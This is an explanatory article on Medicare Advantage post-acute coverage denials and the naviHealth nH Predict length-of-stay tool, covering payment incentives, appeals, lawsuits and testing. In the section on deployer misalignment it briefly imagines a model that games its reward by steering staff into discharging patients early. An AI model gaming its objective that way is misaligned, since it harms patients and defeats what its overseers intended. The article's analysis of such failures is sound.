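# Algorithmic health coverage denials: when AI serves the insurer's aims against the patient's

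## How Medicare Advantage pays insurers and decides what to cover

An algorithmic coverage denial is a health insurer's refusal to pay for care after software has estimated the patient's needs, sorted the claim or suggested a decision. In the United States, the dispute over these denials has centred on Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. Much of it concerns the weeks after a hospital stay, when a patient recovering from a fall or stroke needs nursing and therapy before going home. In 2023, journalists reported that naviHealth, a UnitedHealth Group subsidiary, was using artificial intelligence to set how long such patients could stay in care (Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, *Refusal of Recovery*, 2024). Insurers reply that their automated systems are allowed only to approve requests, and that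 a physician makes every denial that is based on medical grounds.

### The fixed payment

People on Medicare choose between two arrangements. In traditional Medicare, the government pays hospitals, doctors and nursing facilities directly for covered care. In Medicare Advantage, it pays a private plan a fixed amount per member, and the plan pays the providers. Private plans covered 55 percent of eligible people in 2025, according to *Medicare Advantage Program Payment System* (2024, revised November 2025) by the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress. The government paid those plans $494 billion in 2024.

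Medicare bases its payment to a Medicare Advantage plan on the plan's bid, which is what the plan would charge to provide Medicare's hospital and medical benefits (Parts A and B) to an average member, including administration and profit. Medicare compares the bid with a benchmark, which the law sets at 95 to 115 percent of traditional Medicare's spending per person in the same county, before bonuses for plans with high quality ratings. A plan that bids below the benchmark receives its bid plus a rebate of 50, 65 or 70 percent of the difference, and must spend the rebate on extras such as dental care or lower premiums. Medicare also multiplies the bid by each member's risk score, which is calculated from age, sex, earlier diagnoses and a few other facts.

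In a hypothetical example, the benchmark is $1,200 a month, the plan bids $1,000, its rebate share is 65 percent and its members are in average health overall. For a member with a risk score of 1, the plan receives $1,000 + 0.65 × ($1,200 − $1,000), or $1,130 a month. For a sicker member with a score of 1.5, it receives $1,500 + $130, or $1,630. If the member with a score of 1 breaks a hip in March, the plan still receives $1,130 for that month whether it pays for a month in a nursing facility or for nothing, so in the short run it keeps what it does not spend.

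That gives plans a reason to buy less care, but it isn't evidence that they wrongly refuse it. According to MedPAC's *Post-acute care* (2026), a plan that manages care closely may arrange smoother moves between hospital and home and cut out useless treatment, or it may delay or deny treatment that the patient needs. Traditional Medicare creates the opposite incentive because it pays nursing facilities by the day. Facilities may extend stays, and their profit margins on traditional Medicare patients have been in double digits for 20 years. Longer stays in traditional Medicare are therefore a poor measure of how long patients need to stay.

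### What a plan must cover

Medicare Advantage plans must cover everything that Parts A and B cover, except hospice, no matter how much it costs them. They can also add benefits. Medicare Advantage and traditional Medicare use the same legal test, which requires a service to be "reasonable and necessary" for diagnosing or treating an illness or injury.

Traditional Medicare mostly checks claims after the patient has had the care, while private plans usually check beforehand through prior authorization, which means the plan must approve a service before it will pay for it. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), from the health policy research organisation KFF, counts nearly 53 million prior authorization decisions in 2024. In 2026, 95 percent of members belong to a plan that requires prior authorization for a stay in a skilled nursing facility.

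Since January 2024, federal rules have let plans use prior authorization only to confirm a diagnosis or other medical criteria, or to check that a service is medically necessary. A plan may refuse care in a particular setting only if the patient does not meet traditional Medicare's criteria for that setting, so the rule as worded does not let a plan refuse because care costs less somewhere else.

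Post-acute care, meaning care after a hospital stay, comes in four main forms, and their prices differ a great deal. The averages below are for traditional Medicare in 2024 except where marked; private plans negotiate their own rates. The figures for long-term care hospitals come from KFF, and the rest come from MedPAC.

| Setting | Typical patient | Average payment | Average stay |
|---|---|---|---|
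| Long-term care hospital | Has several serious conditions at once | $43,000 per stay (2023) | More than 25 days |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facility | Can take part in about three hours of therapy a day, five days a week | $25,300 per stay | 12.4 days |
| Skilled nursing facility | Needs skilled nursing or therapy every day | $20,970 per stay | 30.7 days |
| Home health care | Needs part-time skilled care and can hardly leave home | $1,937 per 30 days | 49.3 days (2023) |

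Two 30-day periods of home care cost less than a fifth of an average nursing facility stay. Within a stay, the average works out at about $683 a day, so a plan that paid by the day at that rate would save roughly $4,800 by stopping a week earlier. (MedPAC's nursing facility figure includes the patient's own copayments. Estimates of the average for earlier years run lower, at $14,650 to $16,000.)

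Traditional Medicare covers up to 100 days in a skilled nursing facility per spell of illness, normally after at least three days in hospital. The daily copayment from day 21 is $217 in 2026. Coverage lasts only while the patient still needs skilled care every day, and people can honestly disagree about when that need ends or which setting suits the patient. MedPAC found similar patients in different settings and few clear criteria for deciding where each patient should go. It wrote of inpatient rehabilitation, "No easy algorithm can predict whether a beneficiary requires intensive therapy".

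### From the hospital bed to the end of coverage

Suppose an 80-year-old woman in a Medicare Advantage plan has surgery for a broken hip. Her treating doctor decides she is ready to leave the hospital but needs daily therapy in a skilled nursing facility. The hospital's discharge planner looks for a bed, and a request for approval goes to the plan. The doctor's order starts this process, but the plan does not have to approve the care.

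The plan may handle the request itself or pass it to a contractor. The largest contractor is naviHealth, a post-acute care manager that UnitedHealth bought in 2020 and renamed Home & Community Care in 2024. In June 2024, it processed half of all requests for nursing facility admission among the 19 insurers covered by *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a June 2026 report by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG).

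At naviHealth the file goes to a care coordinator, who runs nH Predict, a tool that estimates a patient's needs and length of stay from the records of similar past patients. This can happen while the woman is still in hospital. A January 2022 presentation obtained by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations shows the coordinator completing nH Predict at that point to find the best placement. The coordinator then recommends care or a denial. A medical reviewer, a physician who works for the insurer or the contractor, must sign any denial. Insurers are referring to this step when they say that physicians make the denials, but the signature doesn't show how much the software's estimate influenced the physician.

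The plan has seven calendar days to answer an ordinary request and 72 hours to answer an urgent one, according to *CMS Final Rule Requires Payers to Modify Prior Authorization, Create New APIs*, a summary of the current rule by the law firm Manatt. If the plan refuses, its decision is called an admission denial. The woman can then appeal, usually from her hospital bed, or go home with visiting nurses, or pay for the facility herself.

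Suppose the plan approves. She moves to the nursing facility, where new doctors, nurses and therapists treat her, and the care coordinator follows her progress for the plan. Some weeks later, the coordinator recommends that coverage stop, and the medical reviewer agrees that she no longer needs daily skilled care. The plan makes this decision, called a coverage termination, but the facility has to give her a Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage at least two days before the payments end, even if its own staff think the decision is wrong. Nobody orders her to leave, but if she stays past the end date and loses her appeal, she has to pay for the extra days.

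A patient who wins an appeal may have to appeal again, because the plan can issue a new notice days later. Lipschutz (2026), in *Policymakers Must Address Premature Terminations of Coverage by Medicare Advantage Plans*, describes Mrs. S, an 82-year-old with multiple sclerosis and a broken leg. Her doctors expected her to need at least eight weeks in the facility. She received the first notice on day 7, and over the next six weeks she appealed that notice and five more. Lipschutz writes for the Center for Medicare Advocacy, which represents patients, and chose the case to argue for reform. The account does not mention an algorithm.

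Since January 2025, a plan that has already lost an appeal during the same stay must state what has changed in the patient's condition before it stops paying again. Acentra reviews these appeals in 29 states. Its *Webinar Questions and Answers* attributes repeated attempts to stop payment partly to plans that follow timelines instead of reviewing each case, and partly to nursing facilities whose records don't show why the patient still needs daily skilled care.

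Admission denials and coverage terminations have to be considered separately because most of the evidence covers only one or the other. The inspector general's 2026 report counts requests for admission, so a plan that approved every admission and then ended every stay after a week would have a denial rate of zero. A study of termination appeals excludes patients whom the plan kept out of the facility.

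### Who hears an appeal, and how fast

The two kinds of refusal also have different appeal routes, which merge at the third level. The government's guides *Appeals in Medicare health plans* and *Fast appeals* describe most of the steps, and an information packet from the Medicare Rights Center (2026), a nonprofit that runs a helpline, covers the later stages for terminations.

| Level | Admission denial | Coverage termination |
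|---|---|---|
| 1 | The plan itself: 30 days, or 72 hours if urgent | Quality Improvement Organization: by close of business the day after it has the information it needs |
| 2 | Independent Review Entity: 30 days, or 72 hours if urgent | The same organisation with different staff: 14 days |
| 3 | Office of Medicare Hearings and Appeals, usually an administrative law judge: no time limit | Same |
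| 4 | Medicare Appeals Council: no time limit | Same |
| 5 | Federal district court: no time limit | Same |

For 2026 an admission case must be worth at least $200 to reach the third level and $1,960 to reach the fifth.

After an admission denial, the patient has 65 days to appeal, and the same insurer reconsiders the request first. If it upholds the refusal, it must forward the case to the Independent Review Entity, an outside company that Medicare hires. C2C Innovative Solutions took over that job from Maximus on 1 May 2026, according to *Medicare Managed Care Appeals & Grievances*, a page from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. In a termination case, an outside reviewer called the Quality Improvement Organization decides the first appeal. In appeal statistics, a first-level reversal of an admission denial therefore means that the insurer changed its own decision, perhaps to avoid outside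 review, while a first-level reversal of a termination means that an independent reviewer disagreed with the insurer.

Appeals of coverage terminations move quickly at first, which leaves the patient little time to file. If coverage ends on Wednesday, the notice can arrive on Monday, and the appeal is due by noon on Tuesday. A patient recovering from surgery has about a day to read the form, find the number and call. If the first reviewer sides with the plan, she can ask for a second review, but she risks having to pay the full cost of the days she spends waiting for it. After that, she may wait for a hearing that has no deadline, even though the dispute is about whether she needs therapy now.

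### From the government down to the software

Economists call a party that delegates a task a principal and the party that carries it out an agent. Medicare Advantage involves a chain of these relationships. The government pays the insurer to provide Medicare's benefits. The insurer may hire a contractor to manage post-acute care, the contractor assigns the case to an employee, and the employee uses a tool. Ownership complicates this chain, because the contractor naviHealth belongs to UnitedHealth but has also worked for a competitor, Humana, since 2017.

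Instructions about care can change as they pass from Congress to the insurer, its contractor and the care coordinator. Congress asks for care that is reasonable and necessary. An insurer might ask its contractor for the same care at lower cost, the contractor might turn that into a target for the average length of stay, and the care coordinator might receive only a discharge date. Evidence is needed to show whether anything like this happened. The patient gives none of these instructions. She and her doctor can request care and appeal denials, but otherwise they depend on the government to write and enforce rules on her behalf.

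Most research on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, examines whether a system does what its developers or users want. A system can also be deployer-misaligned, which means that it does what its deployer wants but the deployer's aims conflict with the interests or legal rights of the people the system affects. The deployer is the organisation that puts the system to use and sets the goals, targets and rules around it, here the insurer or its contractor. A plan breaks no duty when it refuses care that a patient would like but does not need, so the legal standard of coverage is a more reliable test of a denial than the patient's wishes.

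The case of the woman with the broken hip can show how this differs from other failures. If the software projected 16 days in the nursing facility and she needed 30, perhaps the company wanted an accurate estimate and got a bad one because its records included few patients like her. Better data would then help, and the company would want it.

A model that pursued a goal nobody gave it would be much stranger. As an invented example, suppose designers rewarded a system for projections that matched patients' actual stays, and it learned to score well by steering staff into discharging people on the projected day. Neither the insurer nor the government would have asked for that. Alignment researchers worry a good deal about such failures, but a tool that only compares patients with old records has little scope for them.

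In the deployer-misaligned version, 16 days may be a fair average for patients like her. The harm begins when managers treat that average as her end date because shorter stays save money, and the staff go along. The software has worked as intended, so making it more accurate or better at following instructions would not give her the other 14 days.

Real cases can combine error and self-interest. If a tool errs towards short stays, its errors save the insurer money, and the insurer has less reason to look for them. The projection of 16 days would look the same whether the mistake was honest or convenient. To tell which it was, an investigator would need to know how accurate the tool was, what targets the company set for its staff, and what managers did when clinicians told them a projection was wrong.

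## Rival explanations for the denials, and what incentives alone predict

In 2019, 85-year-old Frances Walter was in a Wisconsin nursing home with a shattered shoulder. The algorithm nH Predict estimated that she would be ready to leave in 16.6 days, and on the 17th day her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying. Her medical notes described extreme pain, and she could not dress herself or get to the bathroom without help. Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news outlet STAT, obtained records showing that two days before the denial, a naviHealth medical director had cited the 16.6 days in asserting that she no longer met Medicare's criteria. More than a year later, a federal judge called the decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of care.

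The records connect the estimate to the denial, but they leave open why the people involved acted as they did.

### Four explanations

The model may predict badly. Walter was allergic to pain medicine, and a comparison with other shoulder patients might have missed how much that would slow her recovery. Such errors should go in both directions, so some projections would be too long and the plan would pay for days patients don't need. Past records could still bias the estimates towards short stays without anyone intending it. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies algorithmic bias at the University of California, Berkeley, told Ross and Herman that some people leave nursing homes because they can't afford to stay. A model trained on their records would treat the length of those stays as the time the patients needed to recover.

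The prediction may also have been usable until the company deploying it turned it into a savings target. Several former naviHealth employees told Ross and Herman that the algorithm helped them understand patients and that the problem was how the company used it. A fair average does harm once managers treat it as the end date for each patient, as in the broken hip example. UnitedHealth rejects this account. It told the reporters that medical directors base denials on Medicare's criteria and that it does not reward staff for using the tool to deny care. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit brought by patients and their families, denies every allegation it does not expressly admit.

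Reviewers may also defer to the algorithm out of habit, without anyone pressuring them. A doctor with a long queue of files sees "16.6 days" and reads the notes with that number in mind. That doctor would accept a long projection as easily as a short one, and would defer just as much at a plan with no savings target.

The explanation most favorable to insurers is that they are correcting real overuse and would refuse the same care without software. Tom Scully, who ran Medicare under President George W. Bush and later founded naviHealth, said on a 2020 podcast that many Medicare Advantage patients were spending 20 days in a nursing home. He attributed this to Medicare's payment rules and compared it to "Pavlov's bell". If overuse explains the denials, patients denied care should recover about as well as similar patients whose care is approved, and most appeals should fail.

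| If the cause is | Mistakes would | Managers would see an override as | Wrongful denials would fall if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad prediction | Run both ways and be worst for unusual patients | Useful information | The model had better data |
| A savings target | Mostly cut care short | A problem when it lengthens a stay | The company dropped the target |
| Habitual deference | Follow the model's, in either direction | Acceptable, but few staff would make one | Reviewers judged each case before seeing the estimate |
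| Correction of overuse | Be few | Acceptable when the records support it | They would already be rare |

Whether the mistakes favour the insurer is evidence about their cause, because there is no reason to expect honest error or habit to favour it. But this evidence can't settle the cause, since a savings target and a correction of overuse both shorten stays. Telling them apart takes evidence about whether the refused patients needed the care and what happened to staff who said they did. The causes can also work together, since a company that sets a savings target benefits if reviewers tend to agree with the number they are shown.

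### What a denial is worth to the plan

Suppose a plan cares only about money. Its expected saving from refusing to let one patient enter a nursing facility is

Expected saving per denial = (1 − a·r)(C − A) − k

Here a is the share of denials that patients appeal, and r is the share of those appeals they win. C is the cost of the care the doctor requested, A is the cost of what the patient gets instead, and k is the plan's cost of handling the denial and any appeal. The product a·r is the chance that the patient gets the denial reversed. The plan saves C − A only when the denial stands.

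HHS OIG found that patients and their providers appealed 18 percent of denied nursing facility admissions, and that insurers reversed 95 percent of the denials that were appealed. In this illustration, C is $16,000, traditional Medicare's average payment for a stay in 2023 according to KFF. A is assumed to be $3,000, which would buy between one and two 30-day periods of home care, and handling is assumed to cost nothing. The chance that a denial is reversed is then 0.18 × 0.95, or about 17 percent, and the expected saving is 0.829 × $13,000, or about $10,800. If patients appealed every denial and won just as often, the saving would drop to $650, and a handling cost of $650 would eliminate it.

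Patients who don't appeal now would probably win less often than those who do, because people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. If only 40 percent of the denials that now go unappealed would be reversed, then half of all denials would be reversed, and the plan would save about $6,500 per denial issued.

Because patients appeal so few denials, fairer appeal reviewers would barely change how much the plan saves. Even if patients won every appeal they now file, the plan would still save $10,660 per denial. The appeal rate has much more room to rise, and each additional percentage point costs the plan about $124 per denial. On these numbers, an easier appeal form would discourage weak denials more than a better-trained review panel would.

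The formula has no term for whether the patient needed the care. A justified refusal and a wrongful one save the plan the same amount, unless patients who need the care appeal more often or win more often. Incentives alone would therefore lead a plan to refuse too much care and spend too little on telling the two kinds of refusal apart. This can happen without anyone at the plan intending harm.

The 19 insurers in the inspector general's review refused 12 percent of requests for nursing facility admission, and their individual rates ranged from 0.4 percent to 23 percent. Taken literally, the incentive explanation predicts that plans would refuse nearly everybody. Because all 19 receive fixed payments from the same programme, something else must explain why their rates differ so much.

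### What pulls the other way

Patients who go home too soon may end up back in hospital, and the plan pays for that too. Including this cost changes C − A in the formula to C − A − qH, where H is the cost of a hospital stay and q is the increase in the chance of readmission when a denial stands. If H is $15,000 and refusing a nursing facility stay raises the chance of readmission by 10 percentage points, the plan loses $1,500 of its $13,000. The increase would have to reach 87 points before the refusal stopped saving the plan money.

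The financial balance is much closer when a plan ends coverage partway through a stay. At the average of $683 a day calculated earlier for traditional Medicare, ending a stay one day early loses the plan money if it raises the chance of readmission by more than about 5 percentage points. A purely selfish plan therefore has a fair reason to get the last days of a stay right, and a weaker reason to worry about refusing the whole stay. Neither calculation includes harm that the plan may never pay for, such as when a woman never walks properly again or her daughter gives up work to lift her in and out of bed.

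Medicare also gives plans star ratings for quality and pays a bonus to those with four or more stars, as Oliver Wyman's *Understanding and Taking Risk in Medicare Advantage* (2026) explains. If an insurer upholds its own denial and the Independent Review Entity disagrees, that counts against the plan's rating. The insurer can avoid this by reversing the denial at the first appeal. KFF suggests that this may partly account for the 95 percent overturn rate, since insurers may expect few appeals and prefer to concede the ones they get. The rating would then penalise a plan more for defending a bad denial than for issuing one, and it would not help patients who never appealed.

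A plan can also lose members over denials. Holly Hennessy spent months fighting UnitedHealthcare's decision to stop paying for her mother's nursing home stay, and when she turned 65 she refused to buy a Medicare Advantage plan from a friend who sold them. She told Ross and Herman that other friends still call their UnitedHealthcare coverage wonderful, and she agreed that it is wonderful "until you need the big stuff." Most members don't need a nursing facility in any given year, so they have little chance to learn how their plan treats people who do.

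The government also caps the profit that Medicare Advantage insurers can keep, which should make extra savings less attractive. Spencer Perlman, a health care market analyst, told Ross and Herman that companies get around the cap by owning providers, whose profits aren't capped. UnitedHealth has spent billions buying businesses that treat patients, including at home. When one of its plans refuses a nursing home stay and pays one of those businesses instead, some of A goes back to UnitedHealth.

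Nursing homes have their own reason to push for longer stays. They also have the advantage of seeing the patient every day, while the plan relies mostly on records. But a plan that never refused anything would pay for days that nobody needed.

### How the incentive reaches a contractor

In principal-agent theory, a principal and its agent want different things, and the principal usually can't see everything the agent does or knows, so it pays for something it can measure. If that measure covers only part of the job, the agent has a reason to neglect the rest, which economists call a multitask problem. In post-acute care, days and dollars are easy to count, but even an expert may struggle to say whether a patient needed another week.

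The theory also suggests that insurers can use nH Predict for oversight as well as forecasting. Managers at headquarters can't watch thousands of bedside judgments, but they can compare each stay with a projection and ask about the ones that ran over. According to Ross and Herman, insurers welcomed the tool partly because it let them track patients' progress and hold facilities to therapy goals. A projection can serve that purpose even if it is wrong about many individual patients, as long as it gives managers a consistent standard. This is a reason to doubt that the software is incidental, even where an insurer is cutting real waste.

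A shared-savings contract passes the insurer's incentive on to the contractor. The two agree on what a group of patients would normally cost, and if the actual cost is lower, they split the difference. Say the agreed figure is $10,000 per patient and the contractor reduces spending to $8,000. With an equal split, each side gains $1,000. In a full-risk contract, the contractor takes a fixed sum and pays for the care, so it keeps the whole $2,000, or covers the loss if care costs more than the fixed sum.

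naviHealth has offered both. In its early sales pitch, as Ross and Herman describe it, the company proposed to manage members' care for the first 60 to 90 days after they left hospital and to share the savings with the plan. naviHealth's *Health Plans*, an undated page on the company's website, offers to manage post-acute care on a "delegated, full-risk basis". Such contracts need not reward cost-cutting alone. naviHealth's *Partner Benefits*, a page aimed at physician practices, promises "guaranteed savings" and also mentions agreed benchmarks for patients' outcomes.

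In the illustrative example, a contractor with a half share would gain about $5,400 from each admission denial, before its own costs. The plan would bear the losses from a lower star rating and departing members unless the contract said otherwise, so the contractor could want more denials than the plan does. However, naviHealth could end up paying for readmissions, because it lists them among the things it manages. When a UnitedHealth plan hires naviHealth, the gains and losses stay within one group, but Humana has to worry that a competitor owns its contractor.

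If shared savings were enough to drive up denials, contractors should refuse more care than insurers do. HHS OIG found that naviHealth refused 14 percent of requests for nursing facility admission, compared with 11 percent for insurers' own staff and 9 percent for other contractors. NaviHealth's rate fits the prediction, but the other contractors' rate doesn't. The rates don't show what each contract paid for, and the groups may have handled different kinds of patients. Penn LDI's *Reaching Across the Aisle to Lower Health Care Costs* describes a study by the health policy researcher Aaron Schwartz and colleagues, who found no consistent, dramatic drop in the use of care under risk-based contracts. But those contracts put financial risk on organisations that treat patients, while naviHealth decides whether to pay for care that somebody else has ordered.

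naviHealth's own figures support the overuse explanation, if they are right. The company advertises a cut of more than 20 percent in post-acute spending and a fall of more than 15 percent in readmissions from post-acute facilities. Patients who were leaving too early should be going back to hospital more often, not less. But this is marketing, with no account of which patients the company compared, and a contractor that pays for readmissions would try to reduce them even while it cut stays too short in ways that don't lead back to hospital.

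### When an employer pays the claims

In October 2026, six large employers sued UnitedHealth with the opposite complaint, alleging that it routinely approved false, fraudulent and inflated claims at their expense while collecting fees it hadn't disclosed. The employers are Kraft Heinz, Ralph Lauren, Whirlpool, W.W. Grainger, Aramark and Sterling Jewelers (Emerson, 2026, *Kraft Heinz, Ralph Lauren among large employers suing UnitedHealth*). All six are self-insured, which means they pay for their workers' care and hire an insurer to process the claims. No court has yet tested these allegations.

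Together with the Medicare Advantage cases, the suit suggests that the company is stricter with claims when it pays them itself than when a client does. A bad model or a reviewer's habits would not explain that pattern well, since there is no obvious reason for either to change depending on who pays.

One of the six, Grainger (2024), had earlier alleged such a difference within a single insurer. It sued Aetna, alleging that the insurer paid Grainger's claims without the fraud checks it regularly used for plans it insured itself. Kraft Heinz has alleged that Aetna could even gain from a client's overpayments. According to the trade publication BenefitsPRO (2023), Kraft Heinz accused Aetna of overpaying a provider with one client's money and then deducting the excess from the provider's next bill, which most often belonged to a plan that Aetna insured. UnitedHealth was also sued over how it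 recovers overpayments. A federal judge in Minnesota dismissed the suit because the workers who brought it had not shown that they were injured, according to Law360's *Scott et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc. et al*.

But an insurer can also gain by spending less of an employer's money. BenefitsPRO (2022) covered a suit by members of self-funded plans who accused UnitedHealth of paying too little. They alleged that it charged their employers a "shared-savings" fee whenever it recognised less than the provider's full bill, so it earned more by cutting the payment. If both that suit and the new one are right, UnitedHealth's conduct depends on what each contract rewards, not only on who pays the claim.

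The comparison is also loose, because spotting a false bill differs from judging how long an 80-year-old needs therapy, and a company can do one badly and the other harshly for unrelated reasons. A proper test would take one insurer and one kind of request, such as admission to a nursing facility, and compare retirees whose former employer pays with similar patients in the insurer's own Medicare Advantage plans. If the insurer refused patients in its own plans more often under the same coverage rules, money would be the most likely reason. Someone would still have to read the medical records to learn whether the insurer was refusing too much care in its own plans or approving too much for the retirees.

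## How nH Predict estimates a length of stay

A projection like Frances Walter's 16.6 days starts with a form. Ross and Herman described a naviHealth care coordinator filling one in for a man in his 80s who had a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease, diabetes and trouble swallowing. The coordinator typed in his diagnosis and other conditions, then picked answers from menus about how much trouble he had eating with a spoon, whether he could read and understand a newspaper, and how much help he needed to get to the toilet. Within minutes, nH Predict estimated that he would stay 17 days.

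### From the form to a number of days

The tool takes in the main diagnosis, other medical problems, age, living situation, and physical and mental function. It then looks for similar people in a database of about six million past patients and works out an average from their stays. UnitedHealth has not published the formula. In the simplest version of this kind of method, the estimate is the mean stay of the closest matches:

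Estimated stay = (y₁ + y₂ + … + yₖ) / k

Here k is the number of matched patients and each y is the number of days one of them stayed. Suppose the ten closest matches stayed 5, 8, 10, 12, 14, 17, 20, 24, 28 and 32 days. These invented figures add up to 170, so the estimate is 17 days, although only one of the ten stayed exactly 17. The real tool may give closer matches more weight or use a more elaborate model, but no average shows how widely the stays vary.

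The result is a six-page report that estimates the length of stay, how much function the patient will regain, how intensive the therapy will be, how much help the patient will need after leaving and how likely the patient is to return to hospital. It also shows where similar patients went next. Allysia Druga, naviHealth's vice president of clinical operations, listed these contents in a sworn declaration of 4 February 2026. Her declaration supports UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a filing in the lawsuit by patients and their families. Ross and Herman report that the document also includes a target discharge date.

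Some of this is useful. If a woman will probably need help bathing in two weeks, someone can order a shower seat and talk to her daughter now. UnitedHealth describes the tool as a guide for this kind of planning and maintains that it plays no part in denials. Christine Huberty, a lawyer who represents Medicare patients in Wisconsin, told Ross and Herman that her clients never receive the report and that she often finds it only after filing a legal complaint. naviHealth replied that it routinely shares the findings with doctors and patients, even if it doesn't share the report itself.

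### When staff run it

Staff first run nH Predict while the patient is in hospital, to gauge how well she functions and what care she may need. They run it again when she reaches the nursing facility, to update the assessment of her condition and estimate her therapy hours and length of stay.

naviHealth told Ross and Herman that its policy is to wait for the facility's staff to evaluate the patient before this second run. Gloria Bent remembers it differently. Her husband Gary went to a Connecticut facility in 2022 after brain surgery, and his doctors expected him to need eight weeks of rehabilitation. She said naviHealth phoned with a discharge date about halfway through that period before the facility's clinicians had evaluated him, and that two later calls brought different dates.

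The estimate also affects when the plan reviews a stay. Druga stated that nH Predict helps set the date on which the coordinator collects the facility's records and either approves more days or refers the case to a medical reviewer. The coordinator makes the final decision on the schedule, but a patient with a 17-day projection may face a review around day 15, while a 30-day projection could delay it by two weeks. The tool can influence when a plan considers ending coverage even if the reviewer never looks at the estimate.

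Until 2023, nH Predict also had a role in admissions. According to Druga, from 2019 the clinicians who handle requests for nursing facility admission ran an nH Predict report when they referred a request to a medical reviewer. They referred the requests they could not approve themselves, so they were running the tool on cases that might end in a denial. naviHealth stopped this in May 2023, two months after Ross and Herman's first article. Druga gave no reason for the change. Her account partly confirms what one current and one former employee told the reporters that year. At the time, the company would say only that it did not use the tool to make coverage decisions.

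UnitedHealth's lawyers go further than her declaration, which they cite for the claim that medical reviewers "have never relied on nH Predict" to deny admission. The paragraph they cite describes the old workflow and does not contain that claim. Elsewhere she states, in the present tense, that naviHealth does not use the tool to deny care.

### Whether it helps choose the facility

Druga also swore that naviHealth uses nH Predict only for skilled nursing facilities, not for inpatient rehabilitation facilities or long-term care hospitals. She explained that all of the tool's data come from nursing facility stays.

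Notes in the January 2022 presentation that the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations obtained suggest a wider role for nH Predict. They describe the coordinator using it "to determine optimal" placement, which would normally mean choosing among a rehabilitation facility, a nursing facility and home. The subcommittee's staff could not establish who wrote the notes or who they were for. UnitedHealthcare told the staff in October 2024 that the document was wrong if it implied that the algorithm made admission decisions.

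Both accounts could be true. A coordinator might run the tool for a patient whose doctor has requested a nursing facility, then use the result to judge whether the patient could manage at home. The tool would then affect placement even if no one ran it on requests for inpatient rehabilitation. But if staff used it to choose between a nursing facility and a rehabilitation facility, they had no basis for comparison in its data, because everyone in the records went to a nursing facility. Staff couldn't tell from those records whether a stroke patient would have walked sooner with a rehabilitation facility's three hours of therapy a day.

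Druga has worked at naviHealth since 2016 and made her statement under penalty of perjury, which makes it stronger evidence than notes by an unknown author. But she made it to help UnitedHealth avoid handing over documents about rehabilitation and long-term hospitals, whereas the notes predate the lawsuit. The best check would be to look for nH Predict reports in the files of a large sample of rehabilitation requests. UnitedHealth's lawyers say the records they produced for the plaintiffs' rehabilitation requests support Druga, but by their account those requests involved at most two people.

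### From SeniorMetrix to UnitedHealth

The tool is older than naviHealth. After Congress passed the Affordable Care Act in 2010, Tom Scully, then a partner at the private equity firm Welsh, Carson, Anderson & Stowe, came across a small data company called SeniorMetrix. "They had an algorithm," he recalled on a podcast. "I saw it and said, 'This is it.'" He bought the company for $6 million, renamed it naviHealth and raised another $50 million, half of it from Welsh Carson. The other investors included Select Medical, a chain of rehabilitation hospitals.

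In 2015 Scully sold naviHealth to the health care conglomerate Cardinal Health for $410 million. Clayton, Dubilier & Rice, another private equity firm, took it over for $1.3 billion in 2018, and UnitedHealth bought it two years later in a deal valued at $2.5 billion. This roughly sixfold increase in five years reflects how much money buyers expected the whole business, including its contracts and staff, to make. It doesn't measure how accurate naviHealth's estimates were.

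The dates also matter for deciding who was at fault. Walter's denial came in June 2019, almost a year before UnitedHealth owned naviHealth, and her plan belonged to a different insurer. The practice of citing a projection in a denial therefore predates UnitedHealth's ownership, whatever the company changed later.

### What outsiders can't check

naviHealth has released little about the six million patients. A spokesperson told Ross and Herman that the database covers other Medicare Advantage members and includes their location and level of "social vulnerability". A senior manager added that it draws on years of providers' reports about patients' care and outcomes. The company would not give its exact sources or contents, and it has not disclosed the mix of patients by age, race, sex or income. Even the size rests on thin evidence. The former insurance executive Wendell Potter, Potter (2026),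 in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, cites a journal article for the six million, but Ross and Herman had published the figure three years earlier, so the later mentions may simply repeat it.

*Medicare advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence* (Raza, Gerke and colleagues, 2026) is a policy analysis published in *npj Digital Medicine*. Raza, Gerke and colleagues accept that AI could speed up approvals and that some denials reduce wasteful spending. They want insurers to be more open about how their tools approve or deny claims.

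When Ross and Herman asked in 2023, naviHealth could not cite any peer-reviewed study comparing its projected discharge dates with what happened to patients, and it did not share its internal tests. A 2022 paper from Optum, the UnitedHealth division that bought naviHealth, reported on savings, but savings don't show that the estimates were accurate. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance*, a policy brief from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI research, reports that many insurers do not document how accurate their models are or test them for bias.

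In the lawsuit, the patients' lawyers asked for the tool's data, rules and source code. UnitedHealth Group objected that these were irrelevant to whether physicians or software made the decisions, and that it had already produced documents explaining the tool's inputs and uses. The objection has some force, since source code isn't needed to find out who signed a denial. But without the data and the projections, the patients' experts can't measure how often the tool was wrong. Potter notes that the company has since had to turn over internal information. In a July 2026 letter, two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) were still asking UnitedHealthcare which predictive tools it uses, how, and with what limits.

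Instead, the public has a set of disputed cases. nH Predict estimated that Dolores Millam, Holly Hennessy's mother, would recover from a broken leg in 15 days, although her doctor had ordered her to keep weight off it for at least six weeks. She stayed nearly three months, and a judge ruled that the insurer should pay in full. LeadingAge, which represents nursing homes, described a patient whose projected stay was 13.2 days but whose prescription for intravenous medicine ran 16 days beyond that. These are large errors, but people tend to come forward when an estimate is wrong, so the cases can't show how common such errors are.

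The plaintiffs derived the "90 percent error rate" that circulates online from the share of challenged denials that were reversed, as Potter explains. It does not measure the gap between projected and actual days. A denial can be wrong even when the projection was a fair average. A coordinator may also ignore a projection that is off by two weeks, in which case it doesn't cause a denial.

### How to test it

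One basic test is calibration, which checks whether patients with an estimate of 17 days stayed about 17 days on average, and likewise for every other estimate. Giving each of the ten invented patients an estimate of 17 would pass this test perfectly.

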